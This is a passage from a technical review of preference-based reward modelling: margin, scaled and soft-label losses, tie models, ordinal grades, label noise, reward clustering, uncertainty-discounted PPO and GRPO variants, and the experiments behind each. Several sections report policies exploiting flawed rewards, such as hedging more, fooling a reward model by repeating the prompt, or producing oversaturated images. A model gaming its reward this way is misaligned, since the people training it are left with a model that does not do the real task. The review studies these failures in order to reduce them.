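$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(d - m)$$

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists one set of margins that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". A margin of 0 gives the same loss as having no margin, so training still pushes the rewards of negligibly different responses apart without limit.

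A positive margin also inflates small gaps. Suppose raters split 55 to 45 and all of them call their choice slightly better. Averaged over many labels, the margin loss is lowest at a gap of 0.37, compared with 0.20 without a margin. A gap of 0.37 would mean a 59% preference under the Bradley–Terry model.

Wang and colleagues instead multiply the loss by the strength of preference:

$$\text{loss} = -m \log \sigma(d)$$

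A pair with *m* = 3, "much better", counts as much as three copies of a pair with *m* = 1, "slightly better". This weighting leaves the gap for the 55–45 pair at 0.20 and gives less influence to the labels most often wrong. The weights of 1, 2 and 3 are still a guess about how much each grade should count.

Wang and colleagues compared the losses on the same pairs, so each loss had the same amount of data. The figures are RewardBench accuracies for a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which they trained on the pairs either directly or after training it to predict helpfulness ratings.

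| Loss | Trained directly | After training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The scaled loss scored highest both times, but by only 0.7 to 1.2 points, and Interconnects puts the unavoidable error in such scores at 1% to 3%. The researchers also used RewardBench itself to pick the best of several versions of each model. Language models trained with DPO versions of the same three losses won 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% of comparisons on Arena-Hard.

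Neither adjusted loss sets a finite target when a pair has only one label. *Soft labels* do, because they treat a grade as a probability *z*:

$$\text{loss} = -z \log \sigma(d) - (1-z) \log \sigma(-d)$$

If the weakest grade counts as *z* = 0.65, one of the values that Afsharrad and colleagues list, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of 0.62, and training pushes larger gaps back down. A tie would have *z* = 0.5 and a target gap of zero. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) develops this approach for any set of grades between 0 and 1. The approach's weakness is that somebody has to choose the probabilities. If raters who say "slightly better" are actually split 55 to 45, a value of 0.65 makes the target gap about three times as large as it should be.

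### Letting pairs tie

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties decades ago. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that a judge can't perceive very small differences and declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d - \alpha)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2 - 1)\,\sigma(d-\alpha)\,\sigma(-d-\alpha), \qquad \nu = e^{\alpha}$$

Davidson's model of 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning:

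$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\, P(A \text{ wins})$$

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which requires ν = 3 in the Rao–Kupper model (α is then 1.1) and ν = 1 in Davidson's.

When a rater compares two equally good responses, A and B, the plain loss requires the rater to pick a winner, say A. The Rao–Kupper loss, which is the negative log of the probability of the label, also lets the rater call a tie. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes to widen A's lead over B at different reward gaps. Negative values mean the loss narrows the gap.

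| Current gap | Plain loss, A labeled the winner | Push | Rao–Kupper loss, labeled a tie | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | +0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | +0.45 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.31 | +0.27 | 0.88 | −0.37 |
| 2 | 0.13 | +0.12 | 1.40 | −0.67 |

The plain loss keeps widening the gap, however large it is. When the rater declares a tie, the Rao–Kupper loss keeps equal scores equal and narrows any gap between unequal ones. Davidson's loss does the same more weakly, with a push of −0.23 at a gap of 2. When the rater names a winner, the Rao–Kupper loss is a margin loss with a margin of 1.1.

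A single tie label is weak evidence that two responses are equal. In the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3, responses with a true gap of 1 tie 42% of the time, nearly as often as equal ones. When the true gap is near zero, a comparison that allows ties gives only about an eighth more statistical information about the gap than a forced choice, so allowing ties won't greatly reduce the number of raters a developer needs. The main benefit of allowing ties is that a network that memorizes a tie label learns a gap of zero instead of a large false one.

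Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO. DPO has no separate reward model, but it gives each response an implicit reward based on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was. For translation, the language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric, scored them. The researchers used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries, they used a DPO model to find the closest pairs.

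Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO training, with the slightly better response labeled the winner, made the translations and summaries worse. The mixture contained more data than the clear pairs alone, twice as much for translation, so a shortage of data can't explain the decline. Training on the same mixture with either tie model worked about as well as plain DPO on the clear pairs alone, and kept the language model closer to its starting point.

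At one setting, the researchers compared the losses on identical summary data. Another model judged 256 summaries against human-written ones.

| Training on clear and tied pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 58.6% |
| Plain DPO, winners of tied pairs reversed | 60.9% |
| Rao–Kupper | 68.0% |
| Davidson | 68.8% |

Each win rate has a standard error of about three points. Reversing every tied label did no detectable harm, so which response those labels favored mattered little or not at all. The tie models' lead is probably real, although it comes from one run of each. These ties were cleaner than a rater's would be, because the researchers selected them from the closest pairs available. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also extends the Bradley–Terry model to ties.

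### Fitting ordered grades

If raters can say "slightly better" and "much better" as well as "equal", a model can learn where each grade begins. Afsharrad and colleagues use thresholds ζ that divide the range of possible gaps into seven intervals, one for each grade from −3 to 3. The probability of a grade is the difference between two logistic functions. For a slight preference for A, for example, it is

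$$P(\text{slightly better}) = \sigma(\zeta_2 - d) - \sigma(\zeta_1 - d)$$

The loss is the negative log of the probability of the observed grade. Training adjusts the thresholds and the reward model together, so nobody has to choose margins, weights or probabilities. With three grades and thresholds at −α and α, this is the Rao–Kupper model.

Once every pair falls in its correct interval, scaling up all scores and thresholds together lowers the loss further, so both can grow without limit. The researchers therefore added a penalty for large thresholds. They trained reward models from three language models on two datasets. The accuracies below are averages over the six combinations.

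| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordered grades, symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |

Ordered grades had the best averages but came first among these four losses in only 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. Each model was trained with a single random seed, and the rankings are unstable. On the HelpSteer2 data, the margin loss scored 4.5 points higher than the scaled loss on RewardBench with Llama but 5.1 points lower with Mistral.

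The method's clearest advantage is in predicting how strong a preference is. On 448 held-out pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. In the full dataset, 22% of pairs have a grade of zero and another 33% are one grade away, so a model that always answered "equal" would score about 22% and 55%. Adding thresholds to already trained reward models gave at best 16.1% and 48.7%, worse than always answering "equal".

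Afsharrad and colleagues also compared the size of ranking errors. When the plain model scored the wrong response higher, the gap averaged 3.83, which corresponds to odds of 46 to 1. For the model trained on ordered grades, the average was 0.50, or odds of 1.7 to 1. The second model's reward is much better behaved if the gaps in its correct rankings stayed large. But the penalty on thresholds also holds down the scale of all the scores, and GRPO would cancel a change of scale. Separating the two effects would require comparing the average gap in wrong rankings with the average gap in correct ones. The general training recipe also used eight passes through the data, and Wang and colleagues saw a plain loss overfit after one.

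### How much label noise a reward model tolerates

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed some of the labels in four preference datasets. With 30% reversed, reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Keeping only 79% can leave a model little better than guessing, which gets half the pairs right. For example, a model that started at 70% accuracy would fall to 55%.

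Random reversals shrink gaps without changing their order. If a share ρ of labels is reversed, a preference *p* becomes

$$p' = 0.5 + (1 - 2\rho)(p - 0.5)$$

When 30% of labels are reversed, a 95% preference becomes 68%, which is still easy to learn. A 55% preference becomes 52%, and detecting it takes about six times as many labels as before. This loss barely shows on test sets made up mostly of clear pairs. Shen and colleagues observed that predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they reversed more labels. On one dataset, the calibration error, the average mismatch between predicted and actual frequencies, fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The original labels had evidently made the model overconfident, and adding noise partly corrected this.

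Afsharrad and colleagues ran a newer test with ordered grades. Moving every label one grade up or down left accuracy on RewardBench almost unchanged, at 84.6% compared with 84.3%. But such a shift can only turn a slight preference into a tie or a stronger preference, and a tie into a slight preference, so it never reverses a winner.

Replacing labels with random grades lowered accuracy more, to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters. The paper's main text says that performance at 25% matches the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench but not on RewardBench. A random grade favors the wrong response three times in seven, so replacing three quarters of the labels reverses about 32% of clear preferences. The model still kept 86% of its accuracy, consistent with the results of Shen and colleagues.

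The same experiment suggests how much accuracy varies by chance between training runs. Accuracy was 80.8% with three quarters of the labels shifted and 84.6% with all of them shifted. More label noise should not improve a reward model by 3.8 points, so much of that difference is probably chance. Many of the accuracy differences between losses in this section are no larger than that.

Both studies reverse labels at random, regardless of how close the two responses in a pair are. Real raters make most of their errors on near-ties, and some of those errors are systematic, such as favoring the shorter response. A reward model that tolerates random reversals may still learn such a bias.

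### What discarding near-ties costs

The best evidence for discarding near-ties comes from Lin and colleagues, because they compared their filtered subsets with random subsets of the same size. Shen and colleagues also matched the amount of data, but they selected pairs whose texts were dissimilar, not pairs with large differences in quality. Their selection often helped the smallest reward model and made little difference to those with a billion parameters or more. Chen and colleagues used a set of only clear pairs that was smaller than their mixture of clear pairs and ties, so their experiments don't show whether additional clear pairs would have been more useful than ties.

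Lin and colleagues measured gaps with a reward model, so their filter removed pairs that this model couldn't separate, including some that raters may have found easy. Using separate ratings to find ties carries a similar risk. Wang and colleagues found that when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators who compared them directly still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Discarding all pairs with equal scores would remove those fine distinctions along with the real ties. The reward model has to make fine distinctions late in training, when the language model writes mostly good responses.

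A reward model trained only on clear pairs has also never learned that two responses can be equal, so it can give tied responses different rewards. Chen and colleagues measured the reward gaps on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied pairs of translations held out of training. The last column divides the spread of the gaps on ties by the average gap on clear pairs to remove differences in scale.

| Training | Average gap, clear pairs | Standard deviation of gaps, tied pairs | Ratio |
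|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 1.61 |
| Plain loss, ties given a winner | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.00 |
| Rao–Kupper, with ties | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.45 |
| Davidson, with ties | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.43 |

When trained only on clear pairs, the model typically gave tied translations a larger gap than the average gap between a good translation and a bad one. Adding ties under the plain loss cut the spread of the gaps on tied pairs from 13.2 to 4.8, but it shrank the gaps on clear pairs even more, so the false gaps were no smaller relative to the real ones. Only the tie models reduced the ratio of false gaps to real ones. They also had the lowest ratios in the two other settings tested, though their advantage was smaller there.

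The tie models also missed more real differences. When the held-out pairs were sorted into wins and ties using the Rao–Kupper probabilities, the model trained on clear pairs identified 87% of clear pairs and 33% of ties. The model trained with the Rao–Kupper loss identified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties.

If every label names a winner and comes from one rater, discarding the closest pairs is reasonable, provided enough data remain. If the developer can still change the labeling form, adding an "about equal" option lets them keep those pairs and train on them as ties.

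## Experiments on unresolved differences in policy training

Even a reward model trained on ties will score some equally good responses differently, and many developers train against a reward model or an LLM judge that someone else built. During policy training, they can still treat close scores as equal, discount uncertain ones, keep GRPO from enlarging small score differences, or collect more measurements.

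### Treating close scores as ties

Viswanathan and colleagues replace a reward model's scores with whole numbers, so responses with close scores get the same reward. Their method, *reward clustering*, works with an existing reward model and runs separately on each prompt's group of responses.

The algorithm first estimates how uncertain each score is. The reward model scores every response four times, each time with a random 2% of the network's internal values set to zero, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The standard deviation of the four scores, σ, is the uncertainty estimate.

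The algorithm then compares the responses in pairs. If two scores differ by *d* and the errors are normal, the probability that the underlying scores lie within a tolerance Δ of each other is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta-d}{s}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{-\Delta-d}{s}\right), \qquad s=\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}$$

Next it merges responses into clusters, starting with the most similar. It uses *complete linkage*, which lets two clusters merge only if every pair of responses in the merged cluster has a probability above a cutoff. Finally, it assigns the clusters consecutive whole numbers as rewards, starting with the lowest-scoring cluster.

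For the group of four that scored 2.9, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.4, suppose that σ is 0.1 for every score, the tolerance is 0.3 and the cutoff is 75%. The probability is 92% for a gap of 0.1, 76% for a gap of 0.2 and 50% for a gap of 0.3. The algorithm first merges 3.1 and 3.2. The responses that scored 2.9 and 3.4 stay out because each is close enough to only one of the two. The rewards become 1, 2, 2 and 3, and GRPO's advantages become −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training therefore pushes the outer two responses about as strongly as before and no longer pushes the middle two.

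Reward clustering requires evidence that two responses are equal before it merges them, which has an odd effect when scores are very uncertain. If σ were 0.3 instead of 0.1, even two responses with identical scores would have only a 52% probability of lying within the tolerance, so they would not merge. The smallest detectable difference would make such responses easier to tie, because it grows with the error. In practice, the uncertainty estimate may hardly matter. Viswanathan and colleagues varied the number of dropout scores from 3 to 12 and saw almost no change, which suggests that the outcome depends mostly on the tolerance.

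The tolerances were chosen with the help of 13 handwritten prompts. For both Skywork models the tolerance is 10 points, or odds of about 22,000 to 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale. For ArmoRM it is 0.08. ArmoRM's scores for the eight answers about Wimbledon spanned only 0.053, so clustering would give all eight, including the two wrong ones, the same reward unless dropout made those scores very uncertain.

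On the Ties prompts of *RewardBench 2*, clustering made every reward model more specific and less discriminating:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

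Small losses in discriminative ability add up when a prompt has many answers. Skywork V1 scored every correct answer above every incorrect one on 99.0% of prompts with raw scores, but on only 74.5% after clustering. For GRM, the share fell from 83.3% to 35.3%. The gain in specificity is also less certain than it looks in the table. An appendix reports a specificity of 43.6% for Skywork V1 with the standard four dropout scores, instead of 52.5%, and does not explain the difference. If the lower figure is right, clustering would have raised Skywork V1's specificity by about one point.

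### Training on clustered rewards

Treating rewards within a set tolerance as tied removes any error smaller than that tolerance, including systematic error, which averaging can't remove. Viswanathan and colleagues tested this by building a bias into a reward model. In most of their preference pairs, one response was correct and the other incorrect, and both had the same tone. In the other 10% or 20%, the two responses were equally correct, and the preferred one had more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe".

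The policy trained on the raw scores first got better at its tasks and then worse, and when 20% of the pairs were biased, it hedged increasingly. On a riddle that it answered with a casino, it began to put "possibly" in nearly every sentence. The policy trained on clustered rewards hedged less, kept most of its accuracy and eventually gave a sensible answer to the riddle. A simpler remedy, clipping the most extreme 20% of the scores, worked well when 10% of the pairs were biased but failed badly when 20% were.

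The method works well for hedging because the reward for hedging was small compared with the reward for being correct. But a policy can collect a small bonus many times. If each "possibly" added 0.05 points and the tolerance were 0.3, a response with seven more of them than an otherwise equal response would score 0.35 points higher, and the two would no longer count as tied.

In the main experiment, the researchers used the four reward models from the table above to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, without checking any answers. Half the prompts were math and instruction-following problems, and half were ordinary user requests. The researchers used a weak and a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, and ran each setting with three random seeds. These are the average accuracies on MATH, a set of competition problems. The original model scored 47.2%.

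| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, raw | Strong penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Two further benchmarks brought the total to 24 comparisons, of which the paper counts 10 as improvements and none as regressions. It appears to count a difference only if the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages don't overlap. Skywork V2's fall from 51.6% to 33.4% does not count because its three clustered runs had a standard deviation of 28.3 points, which fits two runs near 50% and one near 1%. The failed model answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question, as did some models trained on raw scores. This rule would be lenient, since one collapsed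 run can widen the range enough to keep a large drop from counting as a regression.

The improvements are still unlikely to be due to luck. If clustering had no effect, only one or two of the 24 comparisons would pass this test by chance. The comparisons aren't independent, though, because the same policies were tested on all three benchmarks. The largest gains came with ArmoRM, the most damaging reward model, whose raw scores cut the policy's accuracy on MATH by more than half. Clustering prevented most of that loss, but accuracy still ended below its starting level.

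Besides creating ties, clustering keeps a few extreme scores from dominating a group, because a response that leads by twenty points gets the same reward as one that barely exceeds the tolerance. The researchers did not train a policy on plain ranks for comparison, which would have given the same protection without any ties. All the runs used the same base model and algorithm. Clustering made training take about 15% longer.

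### Discounting uncertain scores

Banerjee and colleagues keep every score but let the policy move less where the score is uncertain. Their version of PPO multiplies each response's penalty for drifting from the original model, π₀, by the variance σ² of its score, and maximizes the average of

$$r-\sigma^2\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}$$

The researchers illustrate the idea with a policy that chooses among three options and sees one noisy estimate of each option's reward. The starting policy picks all three equally often and earns 1.48 on average. They drew 1,000 sets of estimates. A policy that ignored the variances of the estimates had a 39% chance of earning less than the starting policy, compared with 0.15% for one that used them. The example favors the method, because the policy knows the variances exactly and the least certain option is also the worst.

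In the experiments with language models, the variances for GPT-2 came from ten reward models. Those for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Mistral-7B came from the range of plausible scores that an LLM judge gave each response. The researchers trained 80 policies with each method for every combination of model and reward. The share that ended below the starting model fell from 29% to 5% for GPT-2. It also fell in the other six combinations, from a range of 18–48% to a range of 6–41%.

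The method made the outcome more predictable, but the average reward did not differ detectably between the two methods in any combination. If the results were roughly normally distributed, the published averages, variances and risks imply that the policies trained on judges' scores beat their starting models by only 0.02 to 0.22 points on a 100-point scale. In those six combinations, the researchers drew each reward at random from the judge's range and defined the midpoint as the true score. Because this made the error random, the test does not show how the method would perform with a judge that is wrong in the same direction every time.

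The mathematics also needs a correction. According to the paper, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(*r*/βσ²), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the variances differ, adding five points to every score would then change the policy, although such a shift means nothing on the Bradley–Terry scale. The exact solution is

$$\pi=\pi_0\exp\left(\frac{r-c}{\beta\sigma^2}-1\right)$$

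where the constant *c* makes the probabilities add up to one. A shift in the scores now shifts *c* by the same amount and changes nothing.

The policy still favors responses with more certain scores, even when they aren't expected to be better. Suppose that two responses are equally likely at first and have the same score, with variances of 1 and 4. With β at 1, training would raise the probability of the first to 74% and lower that of the second to 26%. This doesn't reduce average quality if the two responses are equally good, and it improves average quality if uncertain responses tend to be worse than their scores suggest.

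Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested how uncertainty and quality are related. They labeled a preference dataset with a large reward model and treated its scores as the true quality. They then trained two smaller reward models on those labels with different random seeds and measured uncertainty as the disagreement between the two about a response. On ordinary responses from a language model, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05).

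The correlation was −0.70 on responses from a policy they had trained to fool one of the two models. This is partly because the fooled model gave all of these responses high scores, so a larger disagreement mostly meant a lower score from the other model, which had learned about quality from the same labels. Still, a developer can treat a large disagreement as a warning that a policy is producing strange responses. One of the reward models they attacked gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt.

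Some methods subtract the disagreement from the reward. On ordinary responses this adds a term unrelated to quality, so Bukharin and colleagues advise against penalizing uncertainty directly during training. The lack of correlation with quality is a weaker objection to shrinkage, as in Kelley's formula, because shrinkage assumes only that the scores of uncertain responses contain larger errors, not that the responses are bad. Disagreement could predict the size of those errors perfectly without correlating with quality. Neither study measured how well it predicts error size.

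### Leaving out the division

A simpler remedy is to leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with and without the division. They tested three rewards: a reward model's score alone, and that score multiplied by each of two measures of how much a response differs from the others in its group. GPT-4o judged the results. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and win rates on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard.

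| Reward | AlpacaEval, divided | AlpacaEval, not divided | Arena-Hard, divided | Arena-Hard, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Score × different wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Score × different meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

The policies trained without the division won more often in five of the six comparisons and gave more varied responses to the same prompt with all three rewards. No single difference is convincing, because the largest is 7.0 points, Anand's threshold for one judge is about 10 points with 500 to 805 prompts, and the researchers trained only one model per setting. However, the agreement among the comparisons makes a real effect likely.

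On math problems with rewards of 0 or 1, the division made little difference, which fits the calculation that such rewards limit how much one group can outweigh another. The evidence from noisier rewards is mixed, because dividing slightly improved the smallest of the film-recommendation models. Leaving out the division also changes the weight of the reward relative to any penalty for drifting from the original model. The researchers did not try dividing every group by one standard deviation for the whole batch, which would have kept that balance roughly constant while still giving less weight to groups whose rewards are close together.

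### Dropping prompts with little variance

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues go further and leave some tasks out of the update. At each step the model makes 16 attempts at each of eight tasks. The algorithm ranks the tasks by reward variance and keeps them from the top down until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. Suppose the eight variances are 0.25, 0.24, 0.20, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. They add up to 1.00, and the first five add up to 0.92, so the algorithm drops the last three tasks.

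To measure what such tasks contribute, the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. They split each update into a part from the reward and a part from two fixed terms, which keep the model close to its original version and its output varied. The part from the reward grew with the variance, while the part from the fixed terms was the same size in every group and so made up a much larger share of the update on low-variance prompts. The fixed terms change the model in the same way whatever the prompt is, and the researchers think they cause a failure in which the model's reasoning stays fluent but no longer depends on the task.

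With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, filtering raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on a box-pushing puzzle and from 67.0% to 77.9% on a navigation game. It made little difference on two sets of math problems, where the model already succeeded more than 90% of the time. The average gain over the four tasks was 6.9 percentage points. With GRPO, the gains on the individual tasks average about 2.4 points, although the paper reports 3.7. With Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, the average gain was 0.8 points.

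PPO gained the most from filtering, even though it does not divide by a group's standard deviation. This is evidence against the idea that filtering mostly repairs the harm done by that division, which the small gain with Dr. GRPO might suggest. The gains also vary a good deal. In another experiment on the box-pushing puzzle, with what appears to be the same set-up, filtering raised success from 15.6% to 23.6%, half the improvement in the main results.

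A more basic problem with noisy rewards is that the method ranks prompts by observed variance, which includes error. For example, a prompt with a true variance of 0.05 and an error variance of 0.80 would have an observed variance of 0.85, while a prompt with a true variance of 0.50 and an error variance of 0.20 would have an observed variance of 0.70. The filter would rank the first prompt higher, although its scores have a reliability of only 0.06, compared with 0.71 for the second.

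Wang and colleagues saw the effect of such noise when they made the navigation game more random, so that the same moves could succeed or fail by luck. Filtering clearly helped when the randomness was at most 50%, but the advantage was gone at 80% and above. Their rewards otherwise came directly from the tasks, where a variance near zero usually means that all attempts succeeded or all failed. If a judge assigns the rewards instead, a developer could first subtract the re-scoring variance, as in the test that Thomson Reuters uses, and rank the prompts by the remaining variance, although this would still count the judge's consistent biases as signal.

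### Replacing scores with win rates

GRPO can also use comparisons in place of scores. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator this way because policies trained on scores had learned to exploit them. Training on one reward model's scores led to oversaturated images, and training on another's led to unnaturally dark ones. In their method, the generator makes eight images for a prompt, a reward model picks the better image in each of the 28 pairs, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins.

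On the researchers' own benchmark of how well images follow their prompts, the original generator scored 61.3%. Training on the best of the score-based rewards raised this to 63.6%, and training on win rates raised it to 69.5%. The generator trained on win rates also ranked first on all four measures of image quality. But the win rates came from a pairwise reward model, UnifiedReward-Think, while the scores came from other models. The gain may therefore come from a better reward model, from comparing images instead of scoring them, or from both. Converting the other models' scores into win rates would have separated these explanations.

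Win rates spread images out, which the researchers argue prevents tiny gaps from being enlarged, but the spread appears whether or not the images differ in quality. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however alike the images are. The algorithm still divides by the group's standard deviation, so a consistent quirk of the judge has as much effect on eight equally good images as a real difference in quality has on eight unequal ones.

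The group of four text responses shows how the remedies differ. The last column repeats the case in which a judge mistakenly scores the fourth response 8.4 instead of 3.4. The win rates are for comparisons that agree with the scores.

| Method | Advantages for 2.9, 3.1, 3.2, 3.4 | Advantages for 2.9, 3.1, 3.2, 8.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.39, −0.28, +0.28, +1.39 | −0.65, −0.56, −0.52, +1.73 |
| GRPO without the division | −0.25, −0.05, +0.05, +0.25 | −1.50, −1.30, −1.20, +4.00 |
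| Clustered rewards | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| Win rates | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

Win rates push the two middle responses apart more strongly than the raw scores do, but in the last column they prevent the faulty score from doing further damage. Leaving out the division instead gives this close group a small update but lets the faulty score produce a very large one.

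The variance of win rates can help distinguish a close group from a clear one. When a judge chooses at random among eight equal images, this variance is on average a third of what it is when the judge ranks eight images consistently. The algorithm loses this information when it divides by the standard deviation of the win rates.

### Measuring again

When a score is too uncertain to use, the developer can have the judge score the response again. Scores vary far more for some responses than for others, so scoring every response equally often wastes calls. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) divides a fixed number of calls according to how much the scores vary. Its algorithm first scores every response a few times, then gives each remaining call to the response with the highest ratio of estimated variance to calls so far. The algorithm uses the upper end of the plausible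 range for each variance, since a few calls can make a highly variable score look stable.

Each response ends up with a number of calls roughly proportional to its re-scoring variance. Suppose four responses have variances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6, and the developer can make 20 calls. With five calls each, the least certain average has a standard error of 0.57. With 1, 1, 2 and 16 calls, every average has a standard error of 0.32. Equal allocation would need 64 calls to do as well. On two public datasets, Saha and colleagues reached the same worst-case error with almost half as many calls as the closest practical alternatives.

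The worst-case error matters if no response may have a badly wrong score. The sum of the error variances is usually more important, because a policy update combines all the scores in a group. In the example, this sum is 0.40 with either equal or adaptive calls. The two methods always give the same sum, because equalizing the error variances raises those of the stable responses by as much in total as it lowers that of the erratic one. The sum is smallest when each response's number of calls is proportional to its standard deviation. With 3, 3, 4 and 10 calls, it falls to 0.28.

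Repeated calls also don't remove the judge's own quirks. In Anand's MT-Bench data, even unlimited calls to the same judge would lower the smallest detectable difference between two responses only from about 1.7 to 1.5 points.

A better judge could reduce the remaining error, and the developer can save it for the pairs that the first judge scores almost equally. Suppose everything is normally distributed and the first judge's scores have a reliability of 0.4, so that its choices achieve 63% of the improvement a perfect judge's would. Sending the closest 38% of pairs to a perfect judge raises this to 86%, while sending a random 38% raises it only to 77%. The closest pairs are worth paying for because, when scores are unreliable, pairs with similar scores can still differ greatly in true quality. The average true gap in those pairs is still about four fifths of the average over all pairs.

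No real judge is perfect, and a second judge that shares the first one's biases would add little information. The second judge should also score both responses in a pair, or every response in a group, so that its strictness cancels out when the scores are compared.

### Do finer rewards train better policies?

Some experiments suggest instead that a reward should separate more responses. Razin and colleagues found that training was slow with an accurate reward model whose scores were squeezed together. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, training with a small judge produced a better model than training with a larger judge whose scores were nearly constant. Wang and colleagues sorted their agents' prompts into four groups by reward variance and trained a separate model on each group. Success fell steadily from the highest-variance group to the lowest.

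These results show that a policy can't learn from responses that all get the same reward, but not that every extra distinction helps. Razin and colleagues' accurate reward model ranked all the responses correctly, so its problem was the scale of its scores, not a lack of distinctions. Wang and colleagues' rewards came from tasks with little measurement error, where high variance mostly reflects real differences between attempts. Prompts with high variance also differ from the others in difficulty. The small judge's extra separation may have been signal, error or both, and scoring the same responses twice would have helped to tell which.

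A reward needs few levels. If scores are normally distributed and contain no error, four well-placed levels keep 88% of their variance and eight keep 97%. Coarse rewards do harm when every response in a group gets the same score, as happened with the larger judge. Reward clustering has the same weakness late in training. If its tolerance stays fixed while the responses become more alike, more groups will form a single cluster, and the policy will stop learning from them. That is right only if the remaining differences are noise, since real differences would still be useful for training.

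The difference in tasks may also explain part of the conflict. Viswanathan and colleagues tested their policies on math problems and on instructions that a program can check. Responses to these tasks are mostly right or wrong, so a reward model's finer distinctions among correct ones add little. Li and colleagues included creative writing in their test, where one story can be slightly better than another in ways that readers care about. Their remedy weakened small gaps without turning any into ties.

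Training three policies could separate the value of finer distinctions from the value of a wider spread of scores. The first would train on a judge's full scores, the second on the same scores rounded to a few levels, and the third on the rounded scores plus random noise that breaks ties and restores the original spread. If the first policy did best and the third did no better than the second, the fine distinctions would contain information. If the first and third did equally well, the fine distinctions would be no more useful than the random noise. None of these studies trained a policy on rounded scores with added noise.
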